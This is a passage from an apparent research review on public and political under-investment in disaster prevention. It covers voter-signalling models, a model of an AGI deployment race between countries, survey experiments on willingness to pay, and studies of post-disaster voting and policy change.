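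A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Of 100 mayors, 80 are honest and 20 want to steer contracts to their friends. Seventy of the honest mayors and 5 of the dishonest ones propose a $10 million flood programme, while the other 10 honest and 15 dishonest mayors propose $30 million. Voters cannot tell a useful drainage tunnel from a useless one, so they can judge a mayor only by the size of the budget. A mayor who proposes $30 million has a 60 per cent chance of being dishonest (15 of 25), compared with about 7 per cent for one who proposes $10 million (5 of 75) and 20 per cent for a challenger from the same pool.

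If voters care enough about honesty, they are right to replace a mayor who proposes $30 million and keep one who proposes $10 million, even in a town that needs the larger programme. Honest mayors who want to stay in office then learn to propose $10 million. After that, voters are right to suspect anyone who proposes $30 million, because only dishonest mayors do.

Voters can check disaster relief more easily than prevention. After a flood, residents can see which houses lost their roofs and whether the money reached the owners. A voter who cannot judge a levee may therefore reasonably reward a mayor for relief but not for prevention. Researchers have found this voting pattern in American presidential elections.

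If this is why voters don't reward prevention, a vivid threat helps less than one might expect. It shows voters that the danger is real but doesn't reveal the mayor's motives, and it gives a dishonest mayor a better excuse to spend. An independent audit or a published engineering standard would help more, because voters could then tell the two kinds of tunnel apart. The experiment in *Who Do You Trust?* supports the point about suspicion. Players contributed less towards preventing a simulated disaster when their leader could profit by exaggerating the cost.

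Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters resist prevention. In national surveys, they found strong support for prevention, even among respondents who distrust government. They suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy event, but seldom hear about prevention. If Gilens and colleagues are right, a politician who advertises a large prevention budget should gain votes, whereas in Gailmard and Patty's equilibrium the politician would lose them.

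### Leaders who cannot prove that they were right

Voters may also never learn whether a precaution was necessary, because a prevented disaster leaves no trace. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models a leader who must decide whether to pay for prevention and whose main goal is re-election. A competent leader knows the true probability of disaster, *p*, while an incompetent one knows only the average probability. If the leader acts, there is a chance *y* that nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened.

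Suppose first that voters look only at results. A leader who does nothing keeps office if no disaster happens, which has probability 1 − *p*. A leader who acts keeps office if the danger turns out to have been real or if nobody finds out, which has probability *y* + (1 − *y*)*p*. The competent leader therefore acts when

*p* > (1 − *y*) / (2 − *y*)

If voters always learn the truth, *y* is 0 and the leader acts only on dangers more likely than 50 per cent. Voters in the model want action whenever the danger is above average, so if the average were 20 per cent, the leader would fail to act on dangers between 20 and 50 per cent that voters want prevented. If voters never learn the truth, *y* is 1 and the leader acts on any danger, however small. The lack of a trace encourages prevention in this model, because voters who see no evidence either way give a leader who acted the benefit of the doubt.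 This contradicts the common complaint that prevention goes unrewarded because it leaves no trace.

The result changes when voters also judge a leader's competence by her decision. If incompetent leaders always acted and competent ones acted only when the danger was high, voters would take action as a sign of incompetence and replace anyone who acted, so no leader would want to act. If incompetent leaders never acted, voters would replace anyone who failed to act, so every leader would want to act. Fishman and Klunover found only two equilibria with such voters, one in which all leaders act and one in which none do. In both, a competent leader ignores what she knows about the danger. Their model applies equally to natural disasters and threats to national security, so it gives no reason to expect better preparation against an enemy.

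### Rivals who would share the disaster

The models so far concern how much a society pays for protection. A society can also increase a danger by rushing, and here an opponent may make things worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. Either country can deploy first and become the leader, which makes the other the follower. Their expected payoffs are

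leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of a working system, and I is the leader's investment. π is the probability that the system is safe, and D is the damage to each country if it is not. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan assumes is close to zero.

The expected damage, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one from the other to compare leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". As an invented example, let π be one half and, in trillions of dollars, let V be 8, I be 1, D be 10 and S be zero. The leader expects to lose 2 (4 − 5 − 1) and the follower expects to lose 5. Each country prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D rises to 100, the leader expects to lose 47 and the follower 50, so leading is still better by 3.

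A country will race once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), which is 2 in this example and doesn't depend on D. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds 12, or 102 with the larger disaster. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because countries there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger disaster widens the region because it raises the value of V needed to gain from deployment without making either country more willing to wait.

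In this model, a warning shot that only convinces both countries that an AI disaster would be worse than they thought does not slow the race, and speeds it up if each believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If a country gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 per cent, it lowers the chance of disaster by 5 points by leading. That reduction is worth 0.5 when D, the harm from a disaster, is 10. Tan calls this extra incentive to lead the "saviour premium", and it lowers the threshold for racing from 2 to 1. If an accident then doubles the country's estimate of D to 20, the threshold falls to zero, and the country would deploy a system of almost no value just to keep its rival from going first.

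Tan treats a warning shot mainly as evidence of how large a disaster would be, but an accident may also show that a disaster is more likely. By Tan's formula, this can slow the race a little if it makes both countries doubt that their systems will work safely. If both lower their estimate of π, the chance that a system works safely, from one half to one quarter, the threshold for racing doubles from 2 to 4. They would then hold back a system worth 3, though not one worth 8.

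The cancellation depends on what a country expects to happen if it waits. In the model, the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that does not strike first keeps the peace. Its expected loss from waiting is about zero, so the damage stays in the comparison and the prospect of a more destructive war deters both sides. With the same figures, the threshold for a first strike would be 12, and it would rise to 102 with the larger disaster. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation, which covers the period before a race begins. In that model, both countries can stably hold back once the damage from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can still count on each other to wait,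 which cannot be settled by algebra.

The result also depends on the winner taking almost all of the prize and on a disaster hurting both countries equally. If the loser received half the prize, neither country would have a reason to go first. If an unsafe system mainly harmed the country that deployed it, that country would have a reason to wait. Other parts of the model matter less. Tan lets the value of AGI grow at random, but the thresholds do not depend on how it grows, and he argues that the damage would still cancel out with more than two players. He sees the acceleration of American and Chinese AI work in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the model, though commercial demand could also explain it.

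Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. One is to make the leader post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice D to remove the suicide region. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region. Another remedy is for the countries to agree beforehand to share the prize. In the example, giving the loser about 45 per cent would raise the threshold to 22, the value above which deployment benefits the two countries combined. A warning shot could therefore still help indirectly if it led governments to adopt such rules.

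### What the models predict

None of these models includes an attacker who adapts to the defence, so most of the entries on adversaries are extrapolations from the models. A rival in Tan's race differs from an adversary because it wants the prize and may intend no harm.

| Model | If a vivid threat appears | If an adversary appears |
|---|---|---|
| People underestimate the probability | Spending rises towards the benchmark and may overshoot it | Spending rises if the enemy makes the danger more salient |
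| The country bears only part of the loss | Spending stays below the benchmark, even if people judge the probability correctly | Spending rises if the enemy would direct the harm at that country |
| Voters suspect waste (Gailmard and Patty) | Little changes unless voters can check how politicians use the money | Little changes, for the same reason |
| Voters judge leaders' competence (Fishman and Klunover) | Either all leaders act or none do, whatever competent leaders know | The same, because the model also covers threats to national security |
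| Rivals race for a prize (Tan) | The race does not slow if only the estimated damage rises, and it speeds up if each side thinks its own system safer | A rival that could win the prize speeds up deployment, but in a nuclear stand-off the fear of a costlier war deters a first strike |

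## Experiments and surveys on threats and willingness to pay

Real dangers differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from a budget why a government spent more on one than on another. Researchers can remove some of those differences in surveys and experiments, for example by asking people to choose between two ways of saving lives, or by telling only some participants that a precaution works. But participants in these studies mostly spend imaginary money, and most respondents to the surveys below were American.

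### Deaths from terrorism, disasters and traffic

If Daniel Gilbert is right that an attacker makes a danger more alarming, people should be willing to give up more to prevent an attack than to prevent an accident. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, tested this in a study published in 2009. He asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths. Some choices compared terrorism deaths with traffic deaths, and others compared natural-disaster deaths with traffic deaths, so the value people placed on each could be measured relative to traffic deaths. For example, a person who thinks preventing 200 disaster deaths is only as good as preventing 100 traffic deaths values preventing a disaster death half as much.

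According to Vanderbilt Law School, respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death. This could reflect a discount for natural disasters as much as a premium for terrorism. If people simply paid extra for protection against enemies, they should have valued preventing terrorism deaths above traffic deaths too, since a careless driver may deserve blame but is not an adversary.

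Viscusi's explanation for such a discount was that some people think those who live in the path of hurricanes have accepted the risk, or even taken on more of it because they expect others to compensate them afterwards. He also pointed to the dread that terrorism creates and to its victims' lack of control over it.

The traffic result does not rule out that people place extra value on preventing harm caused by enemies. Most Americans run a greater personal risk on the road than from terrorism, so they may have valued traffic safety partly for their own sake. That could have offset any extra value they placed on stopping an enemy. Viscusi allowed for differences in how much risk people thought they faced, and even those at little risk from terrorism valued preventing it well above preventing natural disasters. But terrorism and natural disasters differ in more than intent, so this comparison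 cannot isolate the effect of intent. A cleaner test would describe the same bridge collapse to everyone, but tell half that a bomb caused it and half that rust did.

### A hundred risks compared

For *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 3,000 voting-age Americans to compare pairs of risks drawn at random from a list of 100, which ranged from cancer and choking to nuclear war. Each respondent compared 60 pairs and answered one of nine questions about each, such as which risk killed more Americans last year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, or which the federal government should spend more money to reduce. A risk's score on a question is the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

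Respondents had a fairly good idea of which risks kill the most people. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, and they picked the deadlier of two risks 72 per cent of the time. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but 3rd for spending, behind cancer and heart disease. Ignorance of the death toll therefore can't explain why they wanted so much spent on counterterrorism. They ranked terrorism second for unfairness to its victims, after child abuse, and second for the government's responsibility to act, after nuclear war.

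Friedman then estimated how well the answers to the other questions predicted spending priority. With everything else in his model equal, a risk that respondents picked as the more unfair in 10 percentage points more of its comparisons was picked for spending about 4 points more often. The same difference on government responsibility predicted an increase of about 3.4 points. On perceived harm, it predicted an increase of only about 1 point, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. But in a simpler model with just these three measures, the difference on harm predicted an increase of nearly 3 points, so respondents did not ignore harm.

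None of the nine questions was about whether somebody meant to cause the harm. Friedman marked some risks as violent, and these got no extra priority once he held unfairness and the other measures constant. This is weak evidence against the importance of intent, since people may call terrorism unfair because it is deliberate. If so, holding unfairness constant also removes the effect of intent.

Friedman examined intent more directly in a follow-up survey, reported in the supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action*. He asked 500 people to compare risks on unfairness or government responsibility and to give their reasons. When comparing unfairness, people cited the victims' lack of control in 34 per cent of comparisons, the number of people affected in 30 per cent, deliberate infliction of the risk in 19 per cent, and foreign actors in only 8 per cent.

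Respondents gave this reason in 19 per cent of comparisons, but it hardly applies to most of the risks on the list, which are diseases and accidents. By a rough count, 14 of the 100 risks involve people who use force or mean harm, such as homicide, terrorism and the various kinds of war. Only about 26 per cent of random pairs would include at least one of these, so respondents may have given the reason in most of the comparisons where it was relevant. This is uncertain because they could also have applied it to other risks, for example by saying that tobacco companies deliberately inflict smoking on their customers.

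The rankings also allow some closer comparisons. The table gives each risk's rank out of 100 in Friedman's survey, with 1 as the highest.

| Risk | Adversary | Spending priority | Perceived harm last year | Unfairness | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological terrorism | Yes | 14 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Pandemics | No | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 |
| Nuclear war | Yes | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 |
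| Nuclear meltdowns | No | 49 | 92 | 29 | 9 |
| Naval warfare | Yes | 76 | 91 | 79 | 22 |
| Contaminated drinking water | No | 5 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Asteroid collision | No | 97 | 100 | 94 | 83 |

Biological terrorism and pandemics are closely comparable, since both involve disease and respondents thought both had done little harm in the previous year. Yet biological terrorism, which involves an adversary, ranked 23 places higher for spending. There is a similar gap between nuclear war and nuclear meltdowns. The prediction claim implies gaps like these, but respondents may have given biological terrorism priority because they expected more deaths from it. They ranked it above pandemics both for the harm it could do in a disastrous year (9th against 22nd) and for how likely it was to get worse (8th against 37th).

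Other rankings show that the public does not need an enemy to want money spent on a threat. Contaminated water ranked 5th and air pollution 6th, far above naval warfare. Democrats ranked climate change 6th and Republicans ranked it 69th, although neither party sees an adversary behind it. Artificial intelligence ranked 88th, but Friedman ran the survey before COVID-19 and before most people had used a chatbot, so its ranks for AI and pandemics reflect only opinion at that time.

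Friedman's results do not rule out fear as another influence on priorities. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, and 150 laypeople. Worry largely explained why some people wanted more action than others, and their worry depended heavily on how likely they thought the harm was. In Friedman's data, too, worry was closely correlated with spending priority (0.84), slightly more so than unfairness (0.82) and much more so than perceived deaths (0.50). When his main model included all the measures, the effect of worry could not be distinguished from zero, but worry and unfairness overlap so much that the model can hardly separate them. People may worry about terrorism because they find it unfair, or the reverse.

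### Vivid causes and frightening messages

People may also pay more for protection if they can easily picture the danger. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The average offer was about $14 for a policy that covered death from terrorism and about $12 for one that covered death from any cause. The second policy pays out in every case that the first does and in many others, so it cannot be worth less. People apparently offered more for the first because the word "terrorism" brought a particular kind of death to mind.

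This example mixes vividness with hostility, because a terrorist is both easy to picture and an enemy. But Johnson and colleagues found the same kind of error for hospital insurance, where people offered more for a policy that named diseases and accidents than for one that covered a stay for any reason. No enemy was involved, so a specific description alone can apparently raise an offer. Both questions were about insurance that people buy for themselves, and a traveller's willingness to overpay by $2 for a policy doesn't show that he would accept higher taxes for decades.

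Vividness has had much weaker effects in experiments on persuasion. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed these in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found that vivid messages usually persuaded people no better than dull ones, though stories about individual cases were a partial exception. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reached the conclusion in its title by pooling later evidence on many features of messages.

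Messages designed to frighten people have a better record. In *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If answers are normally distributed, the average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. It was also larger for one-time actions than for repeated ones, which matters because preparedness can require both, such as buying a smoke alarm and then testing it every year.

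Other researchers are less convinced that fear changes behavior. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (2013), Carey, McDermott and Sarma pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages strongly increased drivers' fear (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on laboratory measures of their driving.

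The evidence on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening element, and uptake was the same in both groups.

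Such experiments also vary things other than fear. In *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment with nearly 1,500 people, a prominent and threatening computer warning produced stronger intentions to protect data than an inconspicuous and mild one. But the version people saw accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their intentions, and because these two warnings differed in both prominence and threat, comparing them cannot show which mattered.

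### Near misses

Experiments on near misses show that a warning shot can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to operate an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to drive on through a dust storm that might wreck it. People who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. The rover's earlier luck made the risk feel smaller to them, even though it did not make the next drive any safer.

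With Matthew Cronin, they later found that the effect depends on how people understand the event (*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, 2012). People became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided, and more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose gas leaks from a chemical plant at night and the wind carries it out to sea. The owner can tell the town that the plant's safety margins worked, while an inspector can point out that the wind blows towards the houses on most nights. Only the inspector's description is likely to win support for new valves.

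A near miss can hold people's attention and still reassure them, which counts against the claim that a salient threat is enough to make people prepare. But the participants in these experiments decided alone and within minutes. After a real near miss, investigators may publish a report that changes how officials see the event.

### Experience of disasters and facts about prevention

If people learn from vivid dangers, those who have lived through a disaster should support preparedness more than others do. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) tested this with a sample of 2,618 Americans chosen to match the adult population. Respondents divided an imaginary $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards, and said whether they would vote for a dam to protect their town from floods.

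People without any extra information gave a median of 48 per cent of the money to preparedness. People badly affected by disasters in the previous ten years gave about the same amount as those barely affected. The estimates are precise enough to make a difference of more than about $2.5 million unlikely. Because personal accounts can be unreliable, Bechtel and Mannino also used records of injuries and economic damage in each person's county, and again found no link. Experience did not predict support for the dam either. People who expected a disaster in their county supported the dam slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for political attitudes.

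Patience was a better predictor. The most patient third gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient third, and their support for the dam was 6 to 7 points higher on a scale from 10 to 100. The difference in money is small, but its direction makes sense, since preparedness costs money immediately and its benefits come later.

These results weaken the idea that people must experience a danger before they will pay to prevent it, but they do not test whether a whole society needs a salient threat. Everyone in the sample, including those who had never seen a flood, lived in a country where people had watched Hurricane Katrina flood New Orleans in 2005. In the question about the $100 million, people could give more to preparedness only by giving less to relief, so a flood victim may want more of both and still divide the money evenly. Viscusi's results fit this possibility,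 because respondents who had experienced a hurricane valued preventing disaster deaths over a third more than other respondents did.

Bechtel and Mannino also ran two experiments, which provide better evidence about causes because they randomly assigned the information people received. In the experiment on spending, one group read that preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion and that it is much cheaper than relief. This group allocated $5.25 million more to preparedness than people who read only a general introduction, an increase of about 12 per cent over the latter group's $44.4 million. Reading about the kinds of relief a government can provide hardly changed people's answers. The information about effectiveness had about the same effect on people with and without experience of disasters, and on Republicans and Democrats.

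This group learned that prevention works, but it also read about Hurricane Katrina and was told explicitly which policy was better value. Some people may have given the answer the message suggested, and the mention of Katrina may have made the danger more vivid. The result is good evidence that a short message can shift stated priorities, but weaker evidence that knowledge of costs and benefits caused the whole shift.

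In the dam experiment, the researchers set the price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. In every version, the dam would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, and critics objected that the river flooded only once in ten years. Most people supported the dam even at $14 million. Support was 4.8 points higher at $2 million and 1.7 points higher at $8 million, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Cutting the price by six-sevenths therefore raised support, but by less than one might expect.

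Together, the experiments support Sunstein's view that people respond to what they believe a policy will cost and achieve. A government may gain some support for preparedness by showing that it works, without waiting for a disaster. But the effects are far too small to explain by themselves why some countries prepare and others do not.

### Support for preparedness without a recent disaster

Gilens and colleagues read the median of 48 per cent as strong support for preparedness, though it can also be read as reluctance because it falls just short of half. Bechtel and Mannino estimate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which would make preparedness about 3 per cent of the total. Even the lowest ratio that Gilens and colleagues cite, two to one, would make it only a third. On either estimate, the public would like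 preparedness to get a much larger share than it does.

A study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) supports the same conclusion. They told respondents what their state spent on preparedness and relief, what the average state spent, and how much past disasters had cost. Gilens and colleagues report that the average respondent wanted the state to spend about six times as much on each, which indicates a wish for more of both rather than a shift towards preparedness. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, figures on a state's past losses could raise support for preparedness even without forecasts of future damage. Such figures may therefore persuade voters when personal experience does not.

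Gilens and colleagues ran newer surveys, with 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021 they reminded people that more spending might require higher taxes. When asked to choose, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. The researchers also tested whether people would keep this view after reading the other side's arguments, and prevention remained more popular. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only arguments in its favour, and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. In the same test, support for putting relief first fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

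Gilens and colleagues found strong public support for prevention before COVID-19, at its height, and in 2023, after the public had begun to pay less attention to it. This is evidence against the claim that the public supports prevention only while a threat is salient.

In surveys by Gilens and colleagues, people also favoured hypothetical governors who had raised spending on prevention, and rewarded them more than governors who had raised spending on relief. Healy and Malhotra, however, found that voters in real presidential elections rewarded relief but not preparedness. This may be because voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas survey participants are told about it. Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from real votes. American ballot measures on disaster prevention, which present the proposal to voters as a survey does, have been as likely to pass as other measures.

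### Survey answers and budgets that last for decades

That similarity makes it difficult to test the necessity claim with surveys. Asking people about floods makes them think about floods, at least briefly. Their answers show what they want once someone has raised the subject, but the claim is about what they will support when nobody has. Gilens and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking people to write down whatever came to mind about disasters before any mention of prevention. Many brought up prevention unprompted, but the researchers had still asked them to think about disasters.

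Surveys also ask people to decide once, while a preparedness programme needs funding in every budget. If a vaccine stockpile has a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each year, and one refusal ends it, it has only about a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.95³⁰). With a 99 per cent chance each year, the figure rises to 74 per cent. A survey finding of 69 per cent support does not show which rate applies. Renewal may depend on whether a law protects the money, whether a company profits from the contract, and what else the government has to pay for in a bad year.

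Stated preferences leave out most of those pressures. Nobody who allocated $48 million to preparedness in Bechtel and Mannino's survey had to close a school to pay for it, or defend the decision after ten years without a flood. The survey measured patience on the same day as the spending choice, so it could not show whether patient people keep supporting preparedness through a long period without a disaster. Testing that would require questioning the same people over many years, or following real budgets after a disaster has left the news.

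Public opinion may also have less influence on such budgets than the surveys imply. Friedman's respondents ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending. They ranked warfare 24th for spending, below diabetes and prescription drug overdoses, yet the United States has paid for a very large military for decades. Officials might likewise fund protection against a pandemic or a reactor accident even if the public does not make it a top priority, or they might neglect a danger that most voters say they want to prevent.

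## Statistics on what voters and governments do after disasters

Election results and public accounts record what people did when real money was at stake. Natural disasters suit this kind of research because they happen often enough for statistical analysis, and because politicians can choose how much to spend before and after an earthquake but not when it happens.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

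Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their data covered almost all of the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. For each county, they added up spending in the three years before an election and divided it into relief and preparedness. Relief was money paid after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

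A county on the Florida coast gets more disaster relief than one in Ohio, and may also vote differently for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at other elections, and removed any swing that affected the whole country in a given year. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the county's previous vote. The previous vote matters because each extra percentage point for the president's party at one election was associated with 1.8 per cent more relief before the next.

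Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of relief.

Federal budgets followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the government's response to Hurricane Andrew and the Loma Prieta earthquake had focused on its failure to help the victims afterwards, which encouraged the agency to put relief first.

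Counties that suffered more damage got more relief money but not significantly more preparedness money, even though until 1995 official policy steered some preparedness money to places recently hit by disasters. This is the most telling result for the claim that a vivid threat is sufficient to make societies prepare.

### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth $15

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what this neglect cost. They looked at whether counties that had received more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered less damage in the next one. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending went with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage. Nationally, damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. The gain and the cost of spending 1 per cent more are therefore

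damage averted = 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

extra spending = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Dividing the first figure by the second gives $7.37 of damage averted within a single election cycle for each dollar spent. A levee keeps protecting a town after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the benefits of later cycles. They assumed that the protection declines by 6 per cent a year and that the money could have earned 4 per cent a year elsewhere. On those assumptions, all the future benefits of each dollar spent are worth a little over $15 today.

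The standard error of the 0.105 estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27 around the $15 figure, so preparedness very probably paid for itself, but by how much is unclear. The $15 is also an average for money already spent, and the next dollar would avert less damage if officials chose the most urgent projects first. But the calculation counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

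The figure can't be applied to catastrophic technological risks. Floods and storms do damage somewhere in the United States every year, so researchers can compare protected places with unprotected ones. They can't make that comparison for an engineered pandemic that has never happened.

### Do voters prefer relief?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic because they rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. But their further tests found that voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. When the money went to a local government to clear debris, the president's party gained nothing. Voters may therefore have been responding to direct payments rather than to relief itself. The data can hardly show whether voters would also reward direct payments for preparedness, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

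Healy and Malhotra found little support for other explanations. If voters had short memories, they should have responded most to spending just before an election, but spending over the last year and over three years had similar effects. Voters also did not reward large preparedness projects, or projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters seldom hear about prevention, a suggestion that Gilens and colleagues later took up.

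In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, a University of Gothenburg working paper, Hartmann (2023) proposed that voters want effective preparedness but doubt that they will get it. He tested this in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, so residents already know the danger. In 2018 his team asked 810 villagers to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. The team randomly varied whether each candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan, whether the plan had limited the damage, whether he had attended meetings to coordinate relief, and whether he had donated money to the village. This let Hartmann measure how much each detail added to a candidate's support.

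Villagers gave more credit for work on relief than on preparedness, but a plan that had limited the damage won a candidate about as much support as a donation. Villagers who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had produced a good plan also gave more credit for such work. Hartmann concluded that people start out pessimistic about preparedness and may change their minds when they see it succeed.

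Hartmann's evidence that voters value successful preparedness is stronger than his evidence that they are pessimistic about it. He inferred pessimism from the low reward for effort, but the descriptions also told villagers whether the plan had worked, so they did not have to guess. They may have cared less about work on a plan than about attendance at relief meetings. Hartmann also found no sign that a candidate's record of corruption changed the reward for preparedness. This counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation that voters take prevention spending as a sign of dishonesty. However, voters who have been told a candidate's record do not need to infer it from his spending.

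The American pattern also does not hold fully everywhere. Hartmann cites a study by Cavalcanti of droughts in Brazil, which found that voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness as well as relief, though the reward for relief was larger and more consistent.

Hartmann's results, together with the surveys by Gilens and colleagues and by Bechtel and Mannino, make it unlikely that voters dislike prevention, but an American president still has little to gain from paying for it. The reason for this matters mainly when deciding how to change it. Showing people a levee holding back a flood may win over voters who doubted that levees work, but not voters who want a cheque.

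### Policy scores in 85 countries

Governments might improve their policies after disasters even if voters do not reward them for it. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this disaster-reform hypothesis on 85 countries. Earlier researchers had suggested that repeated disasters may encourage reform by gradually changing officials' beliefs, or hinder it by using up the money and staff a government needs to prepare for the next one.

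The test relied on the Hyogo Framework for Action, a plan for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted through the United Nations in 2005. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments graded their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for a minor achievement to 5 for a comprehensive one. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change by subtracting each country's average grade for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

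They then measured how bad disasters in 2007–2011 were for each country by dividing the number of disasters, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses by the country's long-run averages. A score of 2 for deaths means that twice as many people died as usual. The long-run averages came from a database of 10,976 events since 1970, which included epidemics as well as floods, storms and earthquakes. They compared only the events of 2007–2011 with policy, so the test is much smaller than the size of the database suggests.

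Countries that had just had unusually bad years did not improve their grades more than others, which is evidence against the idea that disasters lead to reform. The association was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or losses. Grades for preparedness measures, and for treating disaster risk as a national priority, did rise more after costlier disasters, but this result depended on how many years went into the long-run average.

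Individual countries varied widely. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average, mainly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, yet its average grade did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual. Chile and Swaziland each submitted only one report in each period, so a single generous grader could have produced much of the change.

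Governments also graded their own policies, and a disaster may change how strictly officials grade. A ministry that gave its flood warnings a 4 may give them a 3 after a flood in which the sirens failed, even if it has since bought better ones. Disasters would then appear to lower the quality of policy when they had raised it. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to inflate their grades, because the United Nations attached no money or penalties to them, but that doesn't rule out stricter grading after a disaster.

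The test could also miss quick reforms because of its timing. Suppose an earthquake strikes a country in 2008, and the government passes a strict building code within months. The country's grade rises from 2 to 4 before its first report in 2009 and stays at 4 until 2015. The measured change is zero because the reform had already raised the starting grade. If policy windows close as fast as Kingdon and Birkland suggest, this method may have missed many of the reforms that disasters cause. It would also miss reforms that take ten years, because they would come after the period it measures.

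Given these weaknesses, the disaster-reform hypothesis could still be true for fast reforms or for particular kinds of disaster. But if severe disasters regularly led to large and lasting improvements, some sign should have appeared in at least one of the four measures.

It is unclear how far the result applies to technological disasters. Unlike a flood, a chemical plant or reactor has an operator whom investigators can blame and regulators can shut down. That may make reform easier after an accident, but it also gives the operator a reason to fight it. The Japanese case also shows that the policy scores are a limited guide here. They measure disaster policy in general, so a country could rewrite its rules for reactors with little effect on its scores.

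### How long people remember a flood

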